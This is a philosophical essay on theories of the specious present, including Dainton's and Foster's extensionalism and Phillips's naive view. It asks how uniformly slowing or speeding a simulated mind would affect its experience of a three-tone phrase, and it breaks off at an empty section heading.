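# Theories of the specious present and minds run slower or faster

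## The specious present and what it means to change a mind's speed

The specious present is the short stretch of time that a person seems to experience directly and as a whole. The term entered philosophy and psychology with William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), though a lesser-known writer, E. R. Clay, also used it. Holly Andersen explains in *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience* that the present on a timeline is a point without length separating past from future, while the present in experience seems to have a little breadth.

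Philosophers disagree about what has to go on in a mind for it to have a specious present. Extensionalists think that the experience itself fills a real interval. Retentionalists think that the experience is instantaneous, or nearly so, and only represents an interval. For human beings at their usual pace, the disagreement can seem academic. It matters more for a mind whose every process runs a thousand times slower or faster, as a simulated brain might on another computer, because a real interval would grow or shrink with the processing, while a represented one may not. Few philosophers have asked directly what would happen to the specious present in such a mind, so anyone who wants an answer mostly has to infer it from views developed for other purposes.

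### Why philosophers posit it

Someone who hears three notes of a tune hears the first give way to the second and the second to the third, and she doesn't seem to work this out afterwards. *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), Barry Dainton's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts two ways of learning that something has moved. If a neighbour's dustbin is in the middle of the road instead of on the pavement, one infers that it has moved. If a friend waves goodbye, one simply sees the arm moving. Hearing a melody is like seeing the arm. Yet it is also natural to think that people are directly aware only of the present, which strictly speaking has no duration. So awareness seems to stretch over time and also seems unable to, a conflict that some philosophers call the paradox of temporal awareness.

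A series of separate experiences doesn't remove the conflict. If one listener hears the note C and another hears the note D, neither hears the step from C to D. A single listener who hears both notes in turn may not hear the step either, if the two hearings remain separate episodes. Ian Phillips's *The significance of temporal experience* quotes James on this point: "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession."

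Many philosophers have gone from there to the principle of simultaneous awareness, which Izchak Miller named in 1984. It holds that whoever is aware of a succession is aware of it at a single moment. The nineteenth-century psychologist Volkmann had already stated the core idea, that a mind must represent A and B simultaneously to represent them as successive. The principle is appealing because it offers an explanation of how an experience of succession differs from a succession of experiences. On this account, an experience of succession takes in both notes in a single moment of awareness.

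Miller contrasted the principle of simultaneous awareness with a rival, the principle of presentational concurrence, which holds that the act of presenting a content takes up the same stretch of time as the content itself. This rival is also appealing, because when a traffic light changes from red to green, it is natural to think that one sees the red before the green. But if awareness of the change unfolds over the same time as the change, it does not happen all at one moment, so a theorist has to give up at least one of the two principles. William Stern rejected simultaneous awareness in 1897, calling it a dogma.

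Dainton sorts the resulting theories into three models.

On the cinematic model, each experience is like a still from a film. Both the experience and what it presents have negligible duration. Philippe Chuard, who defends a view of this kind, accepts that people seem to perceive change but denies that they do. He must therefore explain why they seem to, but he does not need a specious present.

In the retentional model, a brief experience presents a longer stretch of time. As the third note sounds, the listener is in a single state that presents that note as current and the two before it as just past. The model therefore satisfies the principle of simultaneous awareness. It descends in part from Edmund Husserl, who used "retention" for the element of experience that holds on to the just-past.

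On the extensional model, the experience lasts about as long as the phrase. The listener hears the first note in one part of the experience and the second in a later part. These parts are co-conscious, meaning she has them together although they happen at different times. Extensionalists such as Dainton and Phillips reject the principle of simultaneous awareness and keep something close to concurrence.

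Not every view fits neatly into these categories. Geoffrey Lee's draft paper *Subjective Duration* (2013) defends what he calls atomism, on which an experience of succession may take time to occur, because the brain process behind it takes time, and still have no briefer experiences as parts. Lee agrees with the retentionalists that the order of the notes is found in the content of the experience, but grants the extensionalists that experiences have some duration. Phillips reports that Simon Prosser sees no good argument for believing in a specious present at all.

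### Four durations

How long something lasts can mean several things even in the simplest perceptual case. Dainton's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, a supplement to his main entry, is a shooting star visible for about a second. He separates four magnitudes:

- R, the duration of the event, here the streak in the sky;
- T, the duration of the stimulus, here the time during which the star's light falls on the eyes;
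- O, the objective duration of the experience, as a clock would measure it;
- S, the phenomenal duration of the experience, meaning how long it feels.

R and T nearly always match, unless something stretches or compresses the signal on its way to the observer. T and O also match well, which is why a violinist can expect listeners to hear two equally long notes as equally long. But T and O differ greatly for very brief stimuli. A 1 ms flash can produce a visual experience of 100 to 400 ms. Experience also starts 60 to 500 ms late, depending on the sense, the task and the person.

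Dainton measures S in a separate unit, the second* (read "second-star"), so that we can say a minute spent watching a pan come to the boil holds more than sixty seconds*. Phenomenal duration is also distinct from what the subject believes about duration. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Andreas Mogensen imagines someone who is convinced, before, during and ever after, that her pain lasted no more than five minutes, though she was in pain for six. She still had six minutes of pain, whatever she believed. Philosophers disagree about whether a long experience has an S at all, and Lee denies that it does.

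The two main models assign S to different things. For an extensionalist, the shooting star produces one experience with an objective duration O and a phenomenal duration S. For a retentionalist, it produces a continuous period of experiencing, also of length O, and at each moment in that period the subject has an experience whose content spans S. So when a retentionalist gives the specious present as half a second, that is how much time the content covers, and the experience itself may be instantaneous.

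### How long is it?

Published estimates run from about 0.3 seconds to 12, a factor of forty, and most of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

Three of the figures come from philosophers who asked how long a stretch of change they could apprehend directly. Galen Strawson puts it at around 300 ms. Dainton tentatively suggests half a second or less. Michael Lockwood considers that short and suggests a second or a second and a half. These estimates rest on careful introspection by a few people, and Dainton notes that few philosophers have been willing to offer a number.

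Vittorio Benussi, an early twentieth-century psychologist of the Graz school, arrived at 0.75 seconds through experiments with a tachistoscope, a device for showing things very briefly. His figure is probably the best of the experimental ones, because he was trying to measure the same quantity as the philosophers, the longest change that a person takes in as one unit, and he knew that a stimulus and the experience of it can differ in length. The same figure also came from a less reliable source. In 1951, J. D. Mabbott traced the usual 0.75 seconds to followers of Wilhelm Wundt in the 1880s, who were looking for a different quantity, the interval that subjects could estimate most accurately. Later attempts to replicate their finding failed.

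Ernst Pöppel's estimate of 2 to 3 seconds rests on a good deal of evidence, but none of it concerns the immediate experience of change. People reproduce the length of a sound or light accurately up to about 2 or 3 seconds and much less accurately beyond that. They hear the even clicks of a metronome in groups lasting up to about 2.5 seconds. When they look at an ambiguous drawing, such as one that can look like a duck or a rabbit, what they see switches roughly every 3 seconds. To test immediate experience, Dainton suggests clapping three times, about a second apart, and asking at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of the first. Most people will presumably say that they only remember it.

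The longest estimate, 12 seconds, comes from James's *The Principles of Psychology*. It is based on listeners' ability to apprehend forty strokes, 0.3 seconds apart, as a whole. With no more than the simplest grouping of the strokes, the number fell to sixteen, so the limit seems to be on how many sounds a person can organise and hold on to. In a 1984 review of the field, the psychologist Paul Fraisse put the perceived present at 5 seconds at most, and Dainton finds even that implausible for a directly apprehended present. Mogensen, in the 2023 working paper that preceded his article, describes typical estimates as less than a second.

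All of these figures are ambiguous between O and S. The ambiguity is harmless in ordinary life, because for people in a normal state seconds and seconds* match closely enough that "half a second" can refer to O and S at once. Dainton makes this point and recommends reading the estimates charitably, as covering both. That reading is not available for a mind running at another speed, because O changes by stipulation and we cannot assume that S changes with it.

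### Changing the speed of a mind

Uniform rescaling changes the speed of every process in a mind by the same factor while preserving the order of events, the ratios between their durations and the causal relations among them. The slowdown factor k multiplies every duration, so a neural event that followed another by 20 ms now follows it by 20k ms. The mind runs slower than the original if k is above 1 and faster if k is below 1.

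Lee imagines that the neural processing in someone's brain speeds up uniformly by a factor of two just before an hour of pain, which makes k one half. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, from birth to death, down to the molecular level. After her death, engineers build a simulation from the recordings and run it several times at different clock speeds. One run finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades, but every run carries out the same computations.

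Simulation suits the thought experiment because computations are usually described without reference to speed. Mogensen points out that the standard model of a computer, the Turing machine, specifies only which state follows which, and nothing in it corresponds to the time the machine spends in a state or between states. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise note that computer scientists usually define algorithms as pure state transitions. They also list, among the challenges to the idea of conscious computers, the claim that physical time constrains conscious experience. Someone who accepts that claim will expect k to matter. Mogensen thinks that a timeless model of consciousness is probably incomplete.

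A mind that has been sped up can find this out by looking at surroundings that have not. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an upload (a mind copied from a brain into a computer) that runs a thousand times faster than the original and watches the outside world through a video camera. Brian Tomasik's forum post *Sentience and clock speed* (2011) quotes the passage to open a discussion of how speed bears on the treatment of such minds. The world would seem to the upload to have slowed a thousandfold, so it could tell that it was fast. Lee's patient could also find out by looking, since the clock on the wall of the treatment room has not sped up with her neurons.

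In a closed simulation, the computer simulates the mind and its whole environment at the same speed, and nobody inside can observe the outside world. *Simulating space and time* (2010), a speculative paper about whether the physical world could be a simulation, illustrates this with John Conway's Life, a program in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. For a pattern inside the game, time amounts to the events that happen to it. A faster run contains the same number of events, so the same amount of simulated time passes. Most of what follows concerns the closed case, because the open one mixes the effect of speed with the effect of a mismatch between mind and world.

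### Which clock counts

Relativity seems to make trouble for the definition of k. Observers moving relative to one another disagree about how much time separates two events, so one might doubt that an experience has an objective duration at all. Mogensen's answer is to identify that duration with proper time, the time shown by an ideal clock that travels with the subject. For a subject moving at speed v relative to some observer, the proper time is

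τ = ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt,

where c is the speed of light and t is the observer's time. Observers disagree about t, and they all agree about τ. The slowdown factor k is then a ratio of proper times: how long a process takes in the rescaled mind, by a clock beside that mind, divided by how long it takes in the original, by a clock beside the original.

If a listener travels on a rocket at 0.9999995 of the speed of light relative to Earth, a phrase that lasts 450 ms for her takes about 450 seconds as measured from Earth. An observer on Earth could fairly call her brain slow. But her cabin clock, her pulse and the air that carries the sound are slowed by the same factor, so the clock shows 450 ms and her k is 1. If a computer on a bench instead runs a simulated mind slowly enough that the phrase takes 450 seconds, a clock on the same bench also shows 450 seconds, and k is 1000. Slowing the computer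 changes how fast the mind's processes run relative to the time that passes where they occur, whereas the rocket changes only the relation between the listener and Earth.

The clock that travels with a simulated subject should be an ideal clock next to the chip, rather than a clock inside the simulation. A simulated clock shows 450 ms for the phrase whatever the speed of the computer, so using it would make k equal to 1 in every closed simulation, and the question about slowed minds would vanish. But the simulated clock is one more process in the computation. An ideal clock moving with the chip disagrees with it, whereas ideal clocks in the rocket's cabin all agree. Mogensen also counts the time that the hardware takes, since he treats the objective time that Simone's experiences occupy as differing hugely from run to run.

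### Three tones at three speeds

The theories can be compared using one example, in which a listener in a closed simulation hears three 150 ms tones, one directly after another. At the original speed her specious present is 500 ms long, so the whole 450 ms phrase fits inside it. This length is the upper end of Dainton's estimate. On Strawson's figure only two of the tones would fit, and on Pöppel's the phrase would fit several times over, but the argument does not depend on the exact value.

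| k | One tone, by the clock on the bench | The phrase, by the clock on the bench | The phrase, by the simulated clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.15 ms | 0.45 ms | 450 ms |
| 1 | 150 ms | 450 ms | 450 ms |
| 1000 | 150 s | 450 s | 450 ms |

The phrase lasts seven and a half minutes at k = 1000 and less than half a millisecond at k = 1/1000. Ordinary people need about 30 ms between two very brief stimuli to perceive one as coming after the other. In Dainton's terms, rescaling a closed simulation multiplies R, T and O by k, but this leaves open what happens to S and whether the listener still has one experience that takes in all three tones.

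The obvious thing to do is ask her. Suppose that someone inside the simulation does so just after the third tone: did the notes come to you together, as a phrase, and how long did it seem to last? Write sₙ for the complete state of the simulation, listener and surroundings included, after n steps. The program fixes each state by the one before:

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ).

Her answer is part of some later state, say the state at step N. The speed of the computer determines when each state occurs, since step n happens at time k·n·δ, where δ is the time per step at the original speed. But k does not appear in f or in the starting state, so it cannot affect any state that follows, and her answer at step N is the same for every k. If she says at k = 1 that she heard a short tune that lasted about half a second, she says so at k = 1000 and at k = 1/1000. (A brain described by continuous equations gives the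 same result, so long as the rescaling really is uniform: it passes through the same series of states at another rate.)

More careful questioning would not help. If she tapped out the rhythm, timed the phrase with a simulated stopwatch or tried the hand-clap test, the results would be the same as at her original speed. So would her memories and unspoken judgements, at least insofar as the computation fixes them. One theorist might predict that at k = 1000 she has no unified experience of the phrase, and another that she has exactly the experience she had before. Both must expect her to say, some minutes later by the bench clock, that she heard three notes as one tune. Her testimony is equally likely on either theory, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

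Mogensen objects to inferring that the experience must be the same because she can't tell the difference. To say that two extended experiences are indistinguishable, we must first decide which moments of each to compare. The three runs agree throughout if we match them by processing step, but not if we match them by the bench clock. After 100 seconds on that clock, the slowed listener is still in the middle of the first tone, which the original listener finished long ago. Matching by step favours the view that clock time is irrelevant, and matching by clock favours the opposite view, so using either to settle the question would assume the answer.

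One might instead require only that the moments can be paired so that the subject can't tell the two in any pair apart. Mogensen's counterexample is a mind with almost no memory that feels a perfectly steady pain, in one case for a second and in another for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain is paired with the moment 2t of the longer. No moment differs from its partner in any way the mind could detect, yet the longer pain seems plainly worse. The example blocks the general inference from "she could never tell" to "there is no difference", and without that inference, the sameness of the reports doesn't settle the three-tone case. It doesn't show that slowing alone makes a difference to experience, because the longer pain need not be a slowed copy of the shorter one. It could involve twice as much processing at the same speed.

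## Dainton's extensionalism: one experience spread over a real interval

The listener will report one tune at every speed, so we can't learn from her testimony whether she still hears the three tones as a phrase. To settle that, we need a theory of what hearing a phrase is. According to Dainton (2000), in *Stream of Consciousness*, it is an event that lasts about as long as the phrase. Its earlier and later parts make up a single experience because the listener experiences them together.

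Dainton calls this relation co-consciousness. If you snap your fingers while looking at your hand, you see a movement, feel it and hear a sound, and you are aware of all three at once. He concludes that co-consciousness is a basic relation that nothing else explains, and rejects the proposal that a single act of awareness takes in all three. He then argues that the same relation holds between experiences at slightly different times. Hearing one note is co-conscious with hearing the next, just as hearing the snap is co-conscious with seeing it.

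Dainton's main reason for extensionalism is that people experience change as immediately as they experience colour or shape, and he requires any acceptable theory to respect this. They experience persistence immediately too, since someone listening to an unvarying tone hears it going on. Change and persistence take time, and Dainton doesn't see how anyone could experience them directly unless experience itself took in an interval.

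Others held similar views before Dainton. As he recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stern argued in 1897 that the notes of a melody can form one whole in consciousness without being simultaneous, and Bertrand Russell proposed in 1915 that neighbouring specious presents share parts. Dainton built on an argument from the philosopher John Foster, who defended the idea in several works from 1979 onwards.

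### How overlap makes a stream

Foster imagines someone hearing a C major scale, played without gaps at a speed that lets her directly hear at most three notes' worth of sound as a succession. If each note lasts one unit of time, her first few experiences have these contents:

- E₁: silence, silence, C
- E₂: silence, C, D
- E₃: C, D, E

C occurs in all three. If these are three separate experiences, she hears C three times, although the pianist played it once. If her awareness is continuous, there must be further experiences between E₁ and E₂, and she might then hear C infinitely often.

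Foster's solution is that the experiences share parts. The last two thirds of E₁ are the very same stretch of experience as the first two thirds of E₂. The listener therefore hears C once, in a stretch that belongs to E₁, E₂ and E₃, as one stretch of road can belong to three bus routes.

Experiences can share parts in this way only if they take time, because two momentary experiences, like two points, can't partly overlap. The overlap also determines where the parts lie. D is missing from E₁, so it must lie in the final third of E₂, the only part that E₁ lacks. The first unit of silence is missing from E₂, so it must lie in the first third of E₁. The same reasoning along the rest of the scale gives each experience parts in the same order and proportions as the notes it presents. Foster concludes that the time that passes in the experience and the time the experience takes are the same, and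 he places both in ordinary time.

He had started from momentary acts of awareness directed at stretches of sound, and the argument led him to give them up. Dainton goes further and drops acts of awareness altogether, because he thinks an act that lasts exactly as long as its content explains nothing that the content doesn't. This leaves a series of experiences, each co-conscious with its near neighbours. Experiences too far apart to be directly co-conscious still belong to one stream if a chain of overlapping specious presents connects them.

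William James described something like this in 1909, in a passage Dainton quotes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement. Two men carry a log. A third takes hold and the first lets go, then a fourth takes hold and the second lets go, and so on. The log never drops, although nobody carries it all the way.

The specious presents in a real stream would be much closer together than in Foster's example. People need 30 ms to notice a succession, so Dainton suggests that a second of experience contains about thirty specious presents whose contents differ noticeably. If each lasts 500 ms, neighbours 30 ms apart share 470 ms, or 94% of their length.

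The sharing of parts lets the overlap model avoid a problem in C. D. Broad's 1923 theory. Broad held that awareness is momentary but that each moment of awareness takes in a stretch of the recent past. Suppose the stretch is half a second and a light flashes for 10 ms. Every act of awareness for the next half second then takes in the flash, and since whatever an act takes in seems present, the flash should seem present for about fifty times as long as it lasted. J. D. Mabbott objected in 1951 that nothing in his experience confirmed this repetition, and that it would make music and speech very hard to follow. Broad later proposed that the repeated content becomes less and less "present", but Dainton replies that a sound would then linger in fainter copies after it should have ended. In the overlap model, the flash occurs once in experience, and the experience of it lasts about as long as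 it seems to.

One difficulty for overlap is that co-consciousness has no direction. If Do is co-conscious with Re, then Re is co-conscious with Do, yet we hear Do flow into Re and never the reverse. Dainton attributes the direction to the sounds themselves. On his view, we hear a note as continuing, just as we see a ball as moving one way, and co-consciousness joins these directed pieces into a longer movement.

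Michael Lockwood raised a more serious problem. He thinks that Do sounds present, then just past, then further past. If Re changes in the same way, the Re that follows Do differs from the Re that precedes Mi, so two specious presents can't share a single Re. Dainton replies that the specious present is very short. If a note passed through ten degrees of pastness within half a second, each would last a twentieth of a second, and he doubts that anyone could notice changes that fine. He attributes the fading that Lockwood describes to memory of longer stretches, such as a whole melody. Over half a second, the only difference is that Re is co-conscious with Do in one specious present and with Mi in the next.

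### Where co-consciousness gives out

Co-consciousness over time can't be transitive, meaning that it can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. As Russell saw, neighbouring specious presents overlap all the way back to this morning, so if the relation were transitive, you would now be directly experiencing what you saw when you woke up. Dainton compares this to a chain, which holds together even though each link passes only through the links on either side.

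The failure of transitivity over time is awkward for Dainton because he also holds, tentatively, that co-consciousness between simultaneous experiences is transitive. Oliver Rashbrook objects that if the two cases differ in their logic, there may be two relations rather than one. Dainton thinks the difference comes from what separation in time is like. For past experiences to seem past, they have to be missing from present experience. He asks us to imagine a being with a stream lasting twelve hours or twelve centuries, every part of which is co-conscious with every other. He thinks we only manage to imagine a large array of simultaneous experiences. If such a being could exist, its experience might have a direction, but nothing in it would resemble our passing present.

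The limit can be written down. Let t and t′ be the times of two experiences in one stream, and let L be the reach of co-consciousness. The two are directly co-conscious if

|t − t′| ≤ L.

The "half a second or less" of the previous section is Dainton's estimate of L. The account so far works equally well for any value of L, so it doesn't settle what happens to L when a mind changes speed. If co-consciousness is a basic relation, it has no inner workings from which to derive its range, and Rashbrook complains that we can then describe only its logical properties. Dainton replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we also know from our own case what it is like to experience things together. But neither the logical properties nor this experience shows whether L is a fixed number of seconds or a fixed number of steps in whatever process produces the stream of consciousness.

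### A fixed reach and a scaling reach

In *On singularities and simulations*, Dainton (2012) considers the possibility that we already live in a virtual world, and what might be disturbing about that. He does not seem to have published anything on the specious present of a simulated mind that runs unusually slowly or quickly, so applying the overlap model to the three tones is an inference, which can be made in two ways.

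Suppose first that L is always half a second on the clock next to the computer, however fast the computer runs. Two moments of experience that were originally u seconds apart are now ku seconds apart, so they are co-conscious only if u is no more than L/k. The specious present therefore covers less of the mind's stream when the mind is slowed down and more when it is sped up.

If the reach L of co-consciousness scales with the process, the condition becomes ku ≤ kL, and k cancels out. The same parts of the stream are then co-conscious at every speed, and only the time they take on the bench clock changes.

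| k | Part of the original stream within a fixed half-second reach | What that amounts to | Length of the specious present on the bench clock, if the reach scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 500 s | over eight minutes of music | 0.5 ms |
| 1 | 500 ms | the whole phrase | 500 ms |
| 1.5 | 333 ms | two tones and part of a third | 750 ms |
| 4 | 125 ms | less than one tone | 2 s |
| 1000 | 0.5 ms | 1/300 of one tone | 500 s |

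With a fixed reach, slowing the listener by little more than a tenth is enough to prevent the start of the first tone from being co-conscious with the end of the third, since the phrase lasts 450 ms at the original speed. At k = 1000, each specious present covers one three-hundredth of a tone. She might still experience sound going on, since Dainton thinks that even a short stretch of a heard note has this character, but she couldn't experience the phrase.

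Her specious present would still sometimes straddle the boundary between two tones, but half a second of the slowed process corresponds to only 0.5 ms of the original. Dainton cites 2 to 3 ms as the smallest gap at which people hear two clicks as distinct, and they need about ten times as long to tell which came first. If those limits reflect how much processing it takes to tell sounds apart, the slowed specious present contains far too little processing for her to notice one tone giving way to another. She would have a long series of overlapping experiences, none containing a discernible change, and after some minutes she would sincerely say that she had heard a tune.

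At k = 1/1000, a fixed reach has the opposite effect. Half a second of bench time contains 500 seconds of the original stream. If the simulated musicians play on, the listener hears more than eight minutes of music as a whole, and the opening bars are co-conscious with the last ones, as two neighbouring notes normally are. Her case is a smaller version of the being whose entire stream is co-conscious. Asked to clap three times, a second apart, she will wrongly say that the first clap has gone by the time she hears the third.

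If the reach of co-consciousness scales with k, the unity of her experience doesn't change. At k = 1000, the phrase is one experience that lasts 450 seconds, with the first tone filling the first 150. At k = 1/1000, it is one experience that lasts 0.45 ms. The shortest experiences that psychophysicists have measured last between 25 and 240 ms, depending on the task and the stimulus, but those measurements come from people at ordinary speed, and the shortest possible experience presumably scales too. The only lower limit Dainton mentions that has nothing to do with brains is the Planck duration, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, below which he says intervals have no physical significance, and 0.45 ms is more than 10³⁹ times longer than that.

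### Which reach fits what Dainton wrote

Dainton usually states the length of the specious present in ordinary units, and in *Stream of Consciousness* he once specifies "half a second of clock-time". His 2023 commentary on Gruber, Block and Montemayor's paper *Physical time within human time* describes the specious present as a single experience that extends through physical time "in much the way it seems to", for a second or probably less. Someone could read these passages as support for a specious present of fixed length.

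In *Stream of Consciousness*, Dainton offers half a second only as an introspective estimate of "my typical specious present", and he allows that the length may vary between species, between people and in one person over time. If it does, he says, total experiences (everything a subject experiences together within one specious present) simply vary in length. He even considers that co-consciousness might reach further in hearing than in sight within a single person, in which case the total experience would be as long as the shortest reach. He could not allow all this variation if he thought that co-consciousness, by its nature, spanned a fixed length of time.

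The variation Dainton has in mind is modest, though, and need not track the speed of the underlying process. A cat's specious present might be shorter than a person's for reasons unrelated to how fast either brain runs. So his tolerance of variation counts against the idea that the specious present lasts half a second for every subject. It also allows the length to scale with processing speed, but doesn't imply that it does.

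Dainton's method gives somewhat more support to scaling. He measures the specious present by asking what a subject is still directly aware of. By that test, the slowed listener's answers would put her specious present at half a second on the simulated clock, which is 500 seconds outside the simulation. A defender of the fixed reach has to accept the test's result at k = 1 and reject it at every other speed. Dainton could do that consistently, since he doesn't regard people as infallible about the unity of their own experience. He suggests that someone who claims to have only partly unified experience may have fully unified experience without knowing it. But he distrusts that claim because he can't make sense of what it describes, and this reason doesn't apply to the slowed listener, who reports something ordinary.

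In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dainton supposes that there are possible worlds like those George Berkeley and Gottfried Leibniz described, where subjects have experiences like ours but there is no physical world. Such worlds would contain felt seconds, which he writes as seconds*, but no seconds. Their inhabitants could presumably hear tunes. If they could, co-consciousness would hold between their hearing of one note and their hearing of the next, and it would stop holding after a while, even though there would be no clock time to measure its reach. So a length in clock time can't be part of what co-consciousness is. Dainton doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and he adds "if such there be" when he mentions the worlds.

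Even if we accept the conclusion, it doesn't follow that the reach of co-consciousness scales. It might be fixed in felt time, at half a second*. For the slowed listener, this matches the scaling reach only if each tone still feels 150 ms long to her. If each tone felt 150 seconds long, half a second* would again cover 1/300 of a tone, and she would lose the phrase for a different reason. The argument from worlds without clocks rules out one way of fixing the reach, but whether she hears the phrase then depends on how long slowed experiences feel.

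Foster's version raises the same issue. He says that each experience extends over a period of real time that exactly matches the period it presents. If "matches" means equal in length, a 450-second experience has to present 450 seconds, and the slowed listener either hears an extremely long phrase or has no single experience of it. If it means having the same order and proportions, a uniform change of speed doesn't affect the match, because the first tone takes up a third of the phrase at both k = 1 and k = 1000. The argument from shared parts establishes only the proportions. Foster infers equal lengths by identifying the time an experience takes with the time it presents, and Dainton calls the identification natural. Dainton's later distinction between seconds and seconds* loosens it by allowing the two times to differ.

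One of Dainton's suggestions, which he presents as speculative, does favour a fixed reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* quote his 2016 proposal that co-consciousness may be transitive after all, even over time. We don't experience our whole past together with the present, he suggests, because the passage of time destroys earlier phases of experience as it creates new ones. If passage destroys each phase after a set period, that period presumably belongs to time itself and doesn't depend on a computer's clock speed. The slowed listener's first tone would then be gone long before her third began. The idea depends on a contested view of time, but it shows how an extensionalist could have a reason for a fixed reach, rather than just assuming one because the estimates are given in seconds.

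A physical theory of experience could supply another reason. Dainton takes no position on how consciousness relates to matter, but he mentions the possibility that some parts of the physical world are intrinsically phenomenal. If so, the laws governing those parts might set the reach of co-consciousness in physical units, as other laws set the range of a force. His theory doesn't rule this out.

On balance, Dainton's writings fit better with the view that the reach of co-consciousness scales with a mind's speed, because he treats the half second as a finding about human beings and never as part of the definition of co-consciousness. He doesn't commit himself to this view, and some of his critics could arrive at it more easily. Simon Prosser says that he can't tell what it would be like for two experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless the earlier one is held in short-term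 memory. If that kind of memory is all that makes the experiences seem to occur together, its span stretches with everything else in a uniformly slowed mind.

### Could one experience last eight minutes?

If the reach scales with k, then at k = 1000 the listener's specious present lasts 500 seconds, more than eight minutes. Many people will find this absurd, because it seems that nobody could keep the first tone in experience for that long.

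Part of the resistance comes from confusing this case with that of the sped-up listener whose specious present has a fixed reach, and who hears eight minutes' worth of music together. Her specious present would have to hold some three thousand tones of the original length. The slowed listener's specious present still holds three tones and a short silence, and it lasts eight minutes because each part takes longer.

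The remaining resistance seems to come from imagining our own stream of consciousness instead of the slowed listener's. We picture ourselves next to the computer, hearing one tone for 150 seconds and then another, and we know we would have lost the first by the time the third began. We would, because for an ordinary listener the 300 seconds before the third tone span the equivalent of 600 specious presents laid end to end. For the slowed listener, they span three fifths of one, if the reach of her specious present scales with the slowdown. To imagine her case from the inside, we would have to imagine hearing a tune in the usual way, with nothing in the experience to reveal how long it was taking.

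For the extensionalist, there is no single moment at which the slowed listener has the whole phrase, and there wasn't one at the original speed either. By the time an ordinary listener hears the third tone begin, the first has been over for 150 ms. The objection that parts of an experience can't be united when one ends before another begins rests on the principle of simultaneous awareness, and it applies to extensionalism at every speed. A critic who accepts a gap of 150 ms but not one of 150 seconds needs to explain why the longer gap prevents unity. Saying that it is too long only repeats the claim that the reach is fixed.

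Presentism offers at least one way to turn the worry into an argument. Presentists believe that only the present exists. If they are right and the present has no duration, extensionalism is false, because no extended experience ever exists as a whole. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes point out that extensionalism is compatible with a presentism that gives the present a brief duration. Suppose that the present lasts one second and that an experience can be unified only if all its parts exist together. Then an experience of 450 ms can be unified, but one of 450 seconds can't, because the first tone stops existing long before the third begins. This argument does not depend on what anyone can imagine. However, a presentist who wants to allow ordinary experiences of change has to make the present long enough to contain them, and it's hard to see why the present should happen to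 be about as long as a human specious present.

The argument also fails if all times are equally real. Dainton calls this position the Block View and thinks it is compatible with the felt flow of experience. On this view, the slowed listener's first and third tones both exist, 300 seconds apart, just as the ordinary listener's exist 300 ms apart. The Block View doesn't guarantee that the slowed listener's tones are co-conscious, but it gives no reason to think the longer gap prevents this.

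## Phillips's naive view: experience takes its timing from its objects

Dainton's theory concerns what makes hearing a phrase one experience. Ian Phillips, also an extensionalist, instead starts by asking how the timing of an experience is related to the timing of what the person experiences.

Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, argues that we can sensibly ask whether experience agrees with its objects only in the case of time, because temporal properties are the only kind that the two manifestly share. Someone who looks at a tomato doesn't have a red experience, at least as far as she can tell, and someone who looks at a plate doesn't have a round one. But a peal of bells and the experience of hearing it both take time.

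Phillips thinks that when perception goes well, an experience inherits its temporal structure from the events perceived. When someone misperceives the order of two events, her experience follows the order in which they seemed to happen. So, on the naive view, experience has every temporal property it apparently presents. If a bang seems to follow a flash, the experience of the bang follows the experience of the flash, whichever happened first.

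People find it natural to think that experience takes its timing from its objects. Someone who has just watched a traffic light change from amber to red will immediately say that her experience of amber came first, but she will reject the question of which of two experiences of coloured patches was itself redder. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist, held a version of the view, and William James found it tempting but dismissed it as too crude.

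Phillips (2009), in *Experience and Time*, his doctoral thesis, derives the view from four claims:

1. Experience consists of events or processes that last and that come before and after one another.
2. People can judge the timing of their own experience only by judging the timing of what it presents.
3. Someone who has an experience of a certain kind is always in a position to know that she does.
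4. An experience can't systematically seem to have a different character from the one it has.

Suppose a listener hears one tone and then another. By the third claim, she is in a position to know the order of her two hearings. By the second, she can know it only through the apparent order of the tones. By the fourth, the apparent order can't systematically mislead her about the order of her hearings, so the two orders can't systematically differ. The argument doesn't depend on how fast her mind runs, so if it works for an ordinary listener, it works for one whose mind runs a thousand times slower. The third claim is the most open to challenge. Phillips reads Ned Block as rejecting it on the grounds that people can have conscious experiences they are in no position to know about.

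### Dennett's charge of confusion

Daniel Dennett thinks views of this kind rest on a mistake. Phillips quotes his advice to "distinguish time represented from time of representing". A historian can write her chapter on 1945 before her chapter on 1939 without getting the order of events wrong. Dennett thinks the brain can do something similar over very short periods. It might produce the content "bang" before the content "flash" and still represent the flash as coming first, and the person would then experience the flash as coming first. Susan Hurley similarly asked why a representation of simultaneous events should consist of simultaneous parts, when nobody thinks a representation of something green must itself be green.

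Phillips replies that the comparison with green fails because time is a special case, since experiences have durations but don't have colours. Dennett's examples from novels, letters and paintings fail for a similar reason. These things have no temporal structure of their own, so they can't show how a medium that does have one represents time. Film does have one, and within a scene the earlier frames normally show the earlier events, so the closest analogy favours the naive view.

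This reply deals with the analogies but doesn't show that experience works like film. Phillips grants that Dennett's alternative is coherent, so the case for a match has to rest on the four claims and on how natural the naive view is.

Phillips and Dennett would also approach a slowed mind differently. For Dennett, the apparent order of events depends only on content, so if a slowed listener's states have the same contents as before, their timing makes no difference to the order she experiences. A naive theorist must check whether experience still matches its apparent objects after the slowdown. For comparison, when a film projector runs at a thousandth of its normal speed, the shots keep their order and relative lengths, but each one stays on the screen a thousand times longer.

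### Order and ratio, but not length

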